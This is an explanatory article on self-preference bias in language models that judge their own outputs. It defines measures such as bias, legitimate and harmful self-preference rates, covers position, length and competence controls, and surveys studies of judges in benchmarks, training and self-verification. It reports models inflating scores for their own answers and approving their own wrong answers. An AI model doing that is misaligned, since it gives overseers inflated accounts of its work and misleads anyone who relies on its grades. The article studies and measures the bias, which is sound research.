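# Self-preference bias when language models evaluate their own outputs: how to measure it and keep it out of self-verification results

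## What self-preference is and why it matters

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to favour its own output over other text when it acts as a judge. Developers and researchers now use language models to grade written work as well as produce it, and much of what a model grades is its own writing. If a model grades its own text too generously, everyone who relies on the grades gets a distorted picture of which answers, and which models, are good.

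### How a language model acts as a judge

Human graders are slow and expensive, and rule-based programs that check answers to open-ended questions are very hard to write. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore tried strong models as judges instead. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, for instance out of ten. Either prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Single answer grading scales better, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes.

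Pairwise judging is also subject to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the order. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Researchers who always put the judge's own answer first could easily mistake position bias for self-preference, so careful researchers run every pair in both orders.

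GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts in 85% of the cases where neither side called a tie, while two human experts matched each other in 81%. This agreement makes using a model as a judge attractive, but it is an average, and a judge with high average agreement can still consistently favour one kind of text.

### Where a model ends up judging itself

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, are the clearest case. A benchmark's maker often picks one strong model as the judge, and that model or a closely related one may also be among the models being judged. Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, uses GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. Its paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), reports that GPT models ranked slightly higher under this judge than under human voters, and Claude models lower.

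OpenAI found a similar pattern in *GDPval* (2025), its benchmark of economically valuable tasks. The automated grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader agreed with the experts less often on outputs from capable OpenAI models. The paper connects this result with self-preference, but lower agreement alone does not show whether the grader favored those outputs.

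The stakes are easier to see in medicine, where a hospital might choose a system based on how a model ranked its answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tests its own models for this effect. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports safety test results, lists a "Claude self-preference evaluation" near the tests of honesty and destructive actions.

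Models also judge themselves during training. In reward modelling, a model scores candidate outputs, and training pushes a model towards outputs that score well. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and compares outputs using written principles, which replaces part of the human feedback. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, count both among the methods in which models supervise themselves and each other. An inflated score can do more damage here than on a leaderboard, because a model trained on it could learn the judge's habits instead of learning to give better answers.

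Self-preference also matters in self-refinement, in which a model writes something, criticizes it and revises it. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) studies a loop of this kind. A "writer" model obtains a dataset, analyses it and writes a short paper. A "grader" model marks the project on 26 rubric items, and the writer revises, twice. Seven current models played both parts in every combination, so in seven of the 49 pairings a model graded itself. A model gave its own final submission about 9 percentage points more than the other graders gave it. The average score rose by 17 points, from 59% to 76%, so the self-grading surplus is about half the size of the gain that the loop seemed to produce. The surplus is also larger than the grader's noise, as repeated marks by one grader on one submission differed by almost 4 points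 on average.

In self-verification, a model judges whether its own answer is correct. It may not see a rival answer, but it can still show the same leniency toward its own. Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 problems and then approves all 100 of its answers. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time, but it has caught none of its 20 mistakes, so the 80% is not evidence of skill at checking.

### What the terms mean

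Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models and from people, and self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own outputs apart from such texts. A preference counts as a bias only when the output's quality does not justify it, as when a model scores its own summary above another that human readers find equally good.

In these definitions, "self" means that the same underlying model wrote the text and judged it, typically under different instructions for the two jobs. Panickssery and colleagues expressly make no claim that a model has any notion of itself, and the measurement doesn't require one. Some researchers also use "self-preference" more broadly, for a judge's preference for text that resembles its own, such as text from another model by the same developer. The Arena-Hard result fits this broader sense because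 it compares OpenAI's models as a group with Anthropic's.

Self-preference and self-recognition can each exist without the other. A judge that rewards short, plain answers might also write that way, and so prefer its own work without knowing who wrote what. Another might recognize its own text every time and still grade it fairly. GPT-3.5 resembled the first judge when Panickssery and colleagues had models assess news summaries one at a time. It showed signs of self-preference although it had almost no ability to tell its own summaries from the rest. Recognition may still cause part of the preference in other models, but that needs separate evidence.

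### The first reports, in 2023

Three papers from 2023 documented the effect in models that developers have long since replaced. Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and model judges and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues then compared how often a model won under its own judgment with how often it won under human judgment. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself, Claude-v1's was 25% higher, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

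The paper took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology, but Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". The judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited and the differences were small. Zheng and colleagues noted that a cleaner test would be hard because it is difficult to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. A strength of the design is that it compares the judges' preferences with human votes. When a model wins because its answers are better, those wins appear in both the judge's and the human voters' results, so they cancel out in the comparison.

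*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee et al., 2023) tested 16 models for "egocentric bias" and five other biases. The models answered 50 questions and then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, under neutral labels such as "System Star". A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer in both orders about 24% of the time. GPT-4 did so 78% of the time and ChatGPT 58%, while InstructGPT was near chance at 28%.

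When the models' real names were shown, GPT-4's self-preference figure fell to 6%. The drop may reflect increased position bias rather than weaker self-preference. In 79% of all pairs, GPT-4 chose the same position in both orders, regardless of which answer was there, which left few pairs in which it could consistently prefer any answer. Koo and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

They also concede that a stronger model writes better answers and so has better grounds for choosing them. To check whether this explained the preference, they compared the models' answers using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and all the models scored nearly alike. This is weak evidence against the quality explanation, because the 16 models ranged from GPT-4 down to systems a small fraction of its size, and BERTScore hardly separated them.

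The third paper, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023), examined tools for scoring summaries, such as BARTScore and GPTScore. These tools give a summary a higher score the more probable it is according to a model, instead of prompting the model for a rating. Liu and colleagues ran 20 such evaluators on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. The evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries written by the model they ran on, most clearly when the writing and scoring models also matched in size and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task). The effect was stronger when the evaluator had only the source article and no human-written summary for comparison.

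This result is not very surprising for scores of this kind. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so it tends to assign high probability to its own text afterwards. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a text is familiar to the model and high when it is unexpected. The 2023 scores cannot show whether familiarity also sways a judge that reads two answers and picks the better one.

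### A judge may prefer itself because it is right

Suppose an experienced accountant and a beginner each fill in the same twenty tax returns, and the accountant then judges whose version of each is better. She picks her own nineteen times. She could be biased toward her own work, but a fair accountant would also pick her own nineteen times if her version really was better that often, so we can't tell which is true from the count alone. The tax office's ruling on each return would help, especially on the one or two she got wrong.

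Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that beats a much weaker rival on every question may correctly prefer itself on every question. Checking whether such a preference is correct requires ground truth, an outside standard of which answer is right or better, such as an answer key, a test suite or human ratings. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that have ground truth: mathematics problems with known answers, multiple-choice questions of fact, and programming tasks checked by tests. This let them separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer and that answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer although the other is better.

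People often use models to grade summaries, essays and medical advice because these tasks have no answer key. Even with ground truth, self-preference can be hard to identify. The questions a judge answered wrongly tend to be hard for it, so it can pick its own wrong answer by accident when it is unsure which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs to this kind of uncertainty.

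Measuring the bias therefore involves several steps in sequence. The first is to define the quantity, because how often a judge picks its own answers reflects both merit and favouritism. The next is to decide which rivals to use and how to handle answer order and ties, and to check that the judge is competent at the task. The analysis then has to hold answer quality fixed, and after that separate favouritism from the judge's difficulty with hard questions. Only a preference that remains after both of these controls needs explaining. Possible causes are the judge recognising its own answers, the familiarity of the text, and a label that states who wrote the answer. The same precautions apply to self-verification, where the bias can distort a model's measured ability to check its own answers. Choosing a remedy comes last because it depends on the cause.

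## Choosing the quantity to measure

The amount of self-preference a study reports can depend greatly on how it defines the term. Chen, Wei and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model from Alibaba, compare its own answers to 500 mathematics problems with those of seven other models. It picked its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it picked its own 86% of the time. But when it picked its own answer and only one of the two was right, its own was the right one about 97% of the time. These figures are compatible because each is a share of a different set of comparisons.

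### Four quantities from one set of comparisons

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's on many questions. An answer key determines which answer the judge should pick only when exactly one of the two is right, so we keep only those questions and call them the disagreement set. Let p be the share of this set in which the judge's own answer is right. A perfect judge would pick its own answer at exactly this rate.

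The raw rate, S, is the share of the disagreement set in which the judge picks its own answer. The bias, B, is the raw rate minus the deserved rate:

B = S − p

A positive B means that the judge picks itself too often, and a negative B means that it picks itself too rarely.

The distinction between legitimate and harmful self-preference gives two more quantities, the legitimate self-preference rate, L, and the harmful self-preference rate, H. As conditional probabilities:

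L = P(judge picks its own answer | its own answer is right)

H = P(judge picks its own answer | its own answer is wrong)

A perfect judge has L = 1 and H = 0. "Harmful" here describes only the outcome, whatever the judge's reason for the pick.

Suppose a disagreement set has 100 questions and the judge's own answer is right in 70 of them, so p = 0.70. The judge picks its own answer in 63 of those 70 and in 18 of the other 30.

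| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Own answer is wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

From the table, L = 63/70 = 0.90 and H = 18/30 = 0.60. The raw rate is 81/100 = 0.81, and the bias is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11.

### How L and H combine into the bias

The raw rate is an average of L and H, weighted by how often the judge is right and how often it is wrong:

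S = p·L + (1 − p)·H

Subtracting p from both sides gives the bias:

B = p·L + (1 − p)·H − p

The terms p·L and −p combine into −p·(1 − L), which leaves the decomposition that Roytburg and colleagues use:

B = (1 − p)·H − p·(1 − L)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term, (1 − p)·H, "unearned credit". It is the share of all disagreements in which the judge picks its own wrong answer, which in the example is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. They call the second term, p·(1 − L), "unrecognized merit". It is the share of all disagreements in which the judge picks the rival's answer even though its own is right, which in the example is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. The difference is 0.11, as before.

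Both terms count mistakes, but mistakes in the judge's favour raise its win rate and mistakes against it lower that rate, so subtracting one term from the other makes the two kinds cancel. In the example, the judge made 25 mistakes, but the bias of 0.11 reflects only the 11 left after cancelling.

### Judges with the same bias and different H

Like the judge in the example, a second judge deserves to win 70 of 100 disagreements. It picks its own output in all 70 and in 11 of the other 30, so it makes 11 mistakes, compared with the first judge's 25. Both judges have a raw rate of 0.81 and a bias of 0.11, but the second judge's H is 11/30, or about 0.37, compared with 0.60 for the first.

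Each judge adds 11 points to its own win rate, so the two are equally bad for running a leaderboard, but the second is much better for self-verification, where a judge has to notice when its own answer is wrong.

H can be high even when the bias B is zero. In 100 disagreements, a third judge might pick its own answer in 52 of the 70 where that answer is correct and in 18 of the other 30. It picks its own answer 70 times, which equals the number of times that answer is correct, so B = 0. But its H is 0.60, and it picks the wrong answer 36 times.

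The bias B also can't exceed 1 − p, because a judge that always picks its own answer has S = 1. If a strong model is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, its bias is at most 0.05, even if it picks its own answer in all 100. Ranking judges by B alone therefore tends to make the strongest models look fair.

A formula from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, leads to a similar result by another route. They suppose that a judge sees the true quality of each answer but adds a fixed bonus, b, to its own. If δ is the true gap in quality between its answer and the rival's, the judge picks itself with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average of the difference:

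DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

If the two answers are equally good, a bonus of b = 0.4 raises the judge's chance of picking its own answer from 0.50 to about 0.60. If the judge's answer is far better, with δ = 3, the same bonus raises the chance only from about 0.95 to 0.97. So two judges with the same bonus can have very different DBG scores if one of them is compared with weaker models.

H has no such ceiling, but for a strong model it is calculated from very few questions, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many. In the example, 30 questions give a margin of error of about ±0.18. For their mathematics test, Roytburg and colleagues list 144 usable wrong answers for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B.

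Neither B nor H is zero for a judge that guesses. If a judge flips a coin, L and H are both 0.5 and B = 0.5 − p. A weak model that deserves to win 30% of the time (p = 0.3) would have a bias of +0.20, and a strong one that deserves to win 70% (p = 0.7) would have a bias of −0.20, although neither favours any model's outputs.

The choice between the quantities therefore depends on what someone wants to find out:

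| Quantity | Value in the example | Question to use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw rate, S | 0.81 | How often does the judge pick itself, for whatever reason? |
| Bias, B = S − p | 0.11 | How much does self-judging change the model's win rate? |
| Legitimate rate, L | 0.90 | When the judge's own answer is right, how often does it pick it? |
| Harmful rate, H | 0.60 | When the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, how often does it still pick its own? |

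H is not enough without L, because a judge that always picks the rival's output has a perfect H of 0 but is useless. If a paper reports p, L, H and the size of the disagreement set, readers can calculate everything else in the table.

### What the papers call these quantities

The names in the literature are confusing, and some papers give similar names to different things.

Chen, Wei and colleagues call their raw rate the "self-preference ratio". It covers every question, including those where both answers are right or both are wrong, and the judge can declare a tie, so the ratio is sensitive to things that have little to do with favouritism. Suppose we add to the example 100 questions on which both answers are right, and the judge calls every one a tie. The judge's ratio falls from 0.81 to about 0.41, though it treats the original 100 questions as before. Chen, Wei and colleagues call the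 86% significantly higher than the 55% for Qwen2.5-72B, but the 86% comes from the disagreement set alone, so part of the gap may come from the change of questions.

The DBG score is a version of B in which Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate the deserved rate from the combined verdicts of three other models. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, but the three other models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the bias is slightly negative even though the raw rate is above one half. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, make the same kind of comparison using an answer key. DeepSeek-V3 won 73% of its comparisons by its own verdicts and 66% by the key, so B is 0.07.

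H appears under at least two names. Chen, Wei and colleagues call it "harmful self-preference propensity" (HSPP) and count verdicts, while Roytburg and colleagues call it the "illegitimate self-preference rate" (ILSP) and average the probability that the judge assigns to a vote for itself. If a judge always gives its own wrong answer a 55% chance of being the better one, its HSPP is 1 and its ILSP is 0.55. HSPP can also be the lower of the two. A judge that always votes for whichever answer comes first has an HSPP of 0, because Chen, Wei and colleagues count contradictory verdicts in the two orders as a tie. Its ILSP is 0.5, because Roytburg and colleagues average the two orders.

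Mahbub and Feng report 1 − H, the judge's accuracy on "harmful cases". They use that term for all comparisons where the judge's own answer is the wrong one, whichever answer the judge picks.

Roytburg and colleagues also write that self-preference bias is "exclusively a function of ILSP". This is true of unearned credit at a given p, but their formula for the overall bias includes L as well. They treat the bias in *Beyond the Surface* as another name for ILSP, but the DBG score averages over all the questions, so it is closer to B.

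### The "legitimate self-preference ratio" is not L

The most misleading name is probably the "legitimate self-preference ratio" (LSPR) in Chen, Wei and colleagues. It sounds like L, but it is the share of the judge's self-picks that were right:

LSPR = p·L / (p·L + (1 − p)·H)

In the example, the judge picked its own output 81 times and was right 63 times, so its LSPR is 63/81 = 0.78, while L is 63/70 = 0.90. In statistical terms, LSPR is precision and L is recall.

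LSPR depends heavily on how good the judge's answers are. If L stays at 0.90 and H at 0.60, but the judge is right in 95% of disagreements instead of 70%, its LSPR rises to 0.97. If it is right in only 30%, its LSPR falls to 0.39. In both cases, the judge picks its own answer 60% of the time when that answer is wrong. This is how Qwen2.5-72B could have an LSPR of about 97% and an HSPP of 86%. It was seldom wrong where a rival was right, but when it was, it usually picked its own answer. A high LSPR is good evidence that most of a judge's self-picks are correct, but very weak evidence that the judge can recognize its own errors.

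### A measure from research on fairness

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define bias differently again. They start from "equal opportunity", a standard for classifiers which requires that people who deserve a positive decision get one equally often whatever group they belong to. Applied to a judge, it requires that a better answer win equally often whether the judge or somebody else wrote it. The judge's own better answers win at the rate L, and a rival's better answers win at the rate 1 − H. The bias is the difference:

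L − (1 − H) = L + H − 1

For the example this gives 0.50, where B was 0.11. The two measures differ even more in Wataoka and colleagues' data on the original GPT-4. Human voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 1,852 of those and in 160 of the other 278, so L is about 0.94 and H about 0.58. The paper reports a bias of 0.52. From the same counts, B is only about 0.02, because voters preferred GPT-4's answers so often that its win rate had little room to rise.

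Both figures are correct. Correcting GPT-4's win rate in this data would lower it by about two points. But a rival that gave the better answer had well under a 50% chance of getting GPT-4's vote, and B doesn't show that. The fairness measure also has the advantage of giving exactly zero to a judge that flips a coin, whatever its p. Its weakness is that it adds L and H, so a high value may mean that the judge is very good at spotting its own right answers, very bad at spotting its own wrong ones, or a mixture of the two.

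### When the judge gives marks or ranks

Many judges give each answer a mark instead of choosing a winner, so L and H don't apply directly. The nearest equivalent of B is the mark a judge gives its own answer minus the mark independent graders give the same answer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that this difference includes the judge's general leniency, so a judge that adds half a point to every answer will seem to favour itself by half a point. Comparing the judge's marks for its own answers with its marks for other models' answers removes the leniency, but its own answers may then get higher marks because they are better.

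Ranking avoids the leniency problem because a judge can't move every answer up a list. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably scores every answer strictly, though its own less strictly than the others.

Rank differences also have a ceiling. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could rank them only about one place higher. It ranked them 0.97 places higher, which is a smaller difference than Terra's but nearly the largest possible. The raw rate at which a judge ranks its own answer above a rival's would also mislead here. That rate was 99.4% for Opus and only 18.8% for Qwen 3.8 27B, although Qwen also ranked its own answers somewhat higher than the other judges did.

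### Two quantities for later problems

A regression coefficient can separate self-preference in marks from leniency and answer quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues predict each mark from an independent human score, the judge's usual leniency and how closely its marks follow the human ones. The coefficient is the number of points the judge adds to that prediction when the answer is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) applies a similar analysis to ten judges and attributes the raw gap between self-ratings and other ratings to differences in quality and to two judges with inflated marks.

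The other quantity is the excess over a control, or how much more often a judge picks its own answer than it picks another model's answer in a comparable position. For the control, Roytburg and colleagues use a matched proxy, which is another model's answer with the same outcome on the same question. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers by other models that are about as good as the judge's own. If the judge in the example also picks other models' wrong answers 60% of the time, its H of 0.60 shows no preference for its own work over theirs.

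## Running the comparison: rivals, order, ties and competence

In a basic test of self-preference, a judge sees its own answer next to a rival's and picks one. How researchers set up this test can change the result a lot. The experiment by Panickssery and colleagues is a useful example because the paper gives enough detail to recalculate some results under different setups, though the models it tested are now outdated.

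GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarized the same 2,000 news articles, 1,000 each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that also contain human-written summaries. Each model then judged its own summaries against those from the other two models and from people, without being told who wrote each one.

### Pairwise choice or individual scoring

In the pairwise format, the judge saw the article with two summaries and answered "1" or "2". In the individual format, it saw one summary and rated it from 1 to 5. To put the ratings on the same scale as the pairwise results, Panickssery and colleagues divided the judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for both summaries. By this measure, GPT-4's self-preference score on XSum was 0.51 against GPT-3.5, 0.53 against Llama 2 and 0.60 against human-written summaries. Its overall pairwise score was 0.71.

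The individual scores look much weaker, but the conversion explains part of the gap, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be compared directly. A judge that always rated its own summary 5 and the rival's 4 would score only 5/9, or 0.56, although it would presumably pick its own every time in a pairwise test. Even a judge that always gave itself 5 and the rival 1 would score only 0.83.

It makes sense to test the judge in the format it will use. A leaderboard built on pairwise votes needs a pairwise test, but self-refinement and self-verification usually involve judging one answer at a time. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested only pairwise choices and left open whether their results hold for individual scores.

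### Which rivals to use

Panickssery and colleagues drew judges and rivals from the same pool, so each judge faced different rivals. GPT-4 competed with two weaker models and Llama 2 with two stronger ones, so GPT-4 would have picked its own outputs more often than Llama 2 even if both had judged perfectly.

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided this by comparing all 11 judges with the same seven rivals, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o and included none of the judges. If one judge then shows more self-preference than another, easier opponents can't be the reason. But a stronger judge should still win more often on merit, and the disagreement sets still differ because they depend on which questions each judge answered correctly.

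The judges came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but the seven rivals included a small Llama and a small Gemma and no Qwen. If judges favour text from related models as well as their own, the Llama and Gemma judges may appear to prefer their own text slightly less than the Qwen judges do for this reason alone.

### Stated verdicts or token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. Panickssery and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them so that they added up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.6 and "2" has 0.2, the judge's confidence in the first summary is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

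Probabilities can reveal a preference that doesn't appear in the verdicts. Suppose a judge always picks whichever summary comes first, with 90% confidence when that summary is its own and 80% when it is the rival's. The verdicts show no self-preference, but the judge gives its own summary a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for its own summary.

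However, some developers don't provide these probabilities. When a judge reasons at length, its reasoning has often determined the verdict before the judge writes it, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. Chen, Wei and colleagues used stated verdicts instead, including ties. A newer option is the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models as judges, and all eight changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

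### Cancelling position bias

Panickssery and colleagues tested every pair of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. These figures combine the preference question with a test of self-recognition, while the table below covers only the preference question.

They mainly handled reversals by averaging the judge's confidence over the two orders. As an alternative, they discarded every pair with a reversal and counted how often the judge picked its own output in the rest. The last column comes from their published counts.

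| Judge | Dataset | Choices reversed | Self-preference, orders averaged | Self-preference, reversals discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 23% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 9% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSum | 58% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 52% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 | XSum | 76% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 100% | 0.51 | almost no pairs left |

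GPT-4 favoured its own summaries on both datasets, GPT-3.5 did so on only one, and Llama 2 showed almost no preference. Discarding reversals exaggerates whichever way a judge leans, because reversed pairs pull the average towards 0.5. It also leaves a selected sample. GPT-3.5's 0.72 on XSum, for example, comes from only 42% of the pairs. Averaging is better for estimating how a judge would affect a benchmark that uses every pair. Discarding reversals is useful for finding which way a judge leans when its preference is stable.

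Using verdicts instead of probabilities made much less difference here. Counting each reversal as half a win for each side gives results within about two points of the averaged probabilities in all six rows.

A verdict that reverses when the answers swap places also gives no information about which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges, shown the answers in one fixed order, agreed with the reference verdict on 47–51% of the pairs that reversed. This is partly because a judge that reverses must be right in one order and wrong in the other. On the pairs that did not reverse, the judges agreed with the reference only 60–69% of the time, so discarding reversals doesn't leave reliable verdicts.

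### Position bias in current judges

Small models still often reverse their verdicts. In a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 76% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Larger models tend to show less position bias, though the improvement is uneven. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders and measured how far the win rate of one position departed from 50%. On MT-Bench, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave very stable verdicts when the same comparison was repeated, so repetition alone would not have exposed its bias. The measure can miss verdicts that change with the order, because a judge that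 favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others can score near zero.

The newest judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts after a swap. But a good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in the MT-Bench test, yet *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Haiku chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once on a set of news summaries. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. Researchers still need to run both orders on their own task, even with a recent judge.

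Some reversals are noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges sometimes changed their verdicts between identical runs, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by sending the original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the answers are swapped. If 8% change after a swap and 3% after a plain repeat, the position effect is about 5 percentage points.

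### Merging two orders into one verdict

When the judge can declare a tie, the two orders can produce several combinations. Chen, Wei and colleagues merge them as follows:

| Verdict in one order | Verdict in the other order | Merged verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer | Own answer | Own answer |
| Own answer | Tie | Own answer |
| Own answer | Rival's answer | Tie |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |

The same rule applies with "own" and "rival's" swapped. One pick and one tie count as a win because, if the judge has the same position bias every time, that pair of verdicts means it slightly favours the answer it picked.

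Yang and colleagues do not let the judge declare a tie, and they count it as choosing its own answer only if it picks that answer in both orders. As in the test by Koo and colleagues, a judge that chose at random would do so in about a quarter of pairs, not half. In Yang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking picked its own answer in both orders in 48% of pairs, but it picked a given answer by another model in both orders only 35% of the time. The gap suggests a bias toward its own answers, which is easy to miss if the 48% is compared with half.

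### When two judges both favour themselves

Panickssery and colleagues had no correct answers to check the judges against, but they could compare the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair written by each model. If both judge perfectly and GPT-4's summary is better in 60% of pairs, GPT-4 picks itself 60% of the time and GPT-3.5 picks itself 40%, so the two rates add up to 1. If they add up to 1.15 instead, both models picked their own summary in at least 15% of pairs, so at least one of them was wrong in each of those pairs.

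Applying B = S − p to each judge shows why this works without ground truth. If the first judge deserves to win at the rate p, the second deserves to win at the rate 1 − p, and the two biases add up to:

B₁ + B₂ = (S₁ − p) + (S₂ − (1 − p)) = S₁ + S₂ − 1

The unknown p cancels, so any excess over 1 is the combined bias of the two judges. The sum doesn't show how much of that bias comes from each judge, and it can be exactly 1 when one judge overrates itself and the other underrates itself by the same amount.

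The sums in the experiment did exceed 1, but an incompetent judge can produce the same result. Panickssery and colleagues also collected 900 human comparisons, in which people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. If GPT-4 had picked itself over Llama 2 63% of the time, and Llama 2 had chosen by position and so picked itself 50% of the time on average, the sum would have been 1.13 without either model favouring its own text. The sums also used probabilities rather than verdicts, so they can exceed 1 even when both judges favour the same summary, as with self-preference scores of 0.9 and 0.3.

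The human ratings are more direct evidence. Panickssery and colleagues conclude from them that the models, especially GPT-4, favoured their own summaries more than the differences in quality justified. But GPT-4's overall scores of 0.71 and 0.91 overstate the gap, because they include comparisons with human-written summaries, where all three judges favoured their own most strongly.

### Length

A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will seem to favour itself. Panickssery and colleagues limited this problem by asking for summaries of one sentence and at most 30 words on XSum, and of three or four lines with fewer than 20 words each on CNN/DailyMail. They also removed bullet points and opening remarks from the CNN/DailyMail summaries, since these might reveal the author.

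A low correlation between length and verdict on ordinary answers doesn't show that a judge is unaffected by padding. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer contained extra filler. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All three had near-zero correlations in the study by Norman and colleagues. When the shorter answer had lost real content, all five judges in *Judging the Judges* mostly preferred the complete one.

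A word limit is the simplest protection against length bias when the task allows one. Otherwise, researchers can check whether the judge favours longer answers when neither answer is its own.

### Checking that the judge is competent

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can look fair or biased by chance, so Yang and colleagues test competence first. Two stronger models score all the answers on a ten-point scale. Each judge then sees, in random order, 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. A judge passes if it picks the higher-scoring answer in at least 80 pairs.

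Seven of the 20 judges failed the competence check. Llama-3.2-3B picked the better answer only 51% of the time, and its measured self-preference was almost zero. In the main test, it picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, far below the 25% expected if it chose at random in each order, so it was probably choosing by position. GLM-4.5-Air picked the better answer 52% of the time but showed a statistically significant preference for its own answers. Without the check, Llama would have looked like one of the fairest judges in the study, and GLM would have looked competent but biased.

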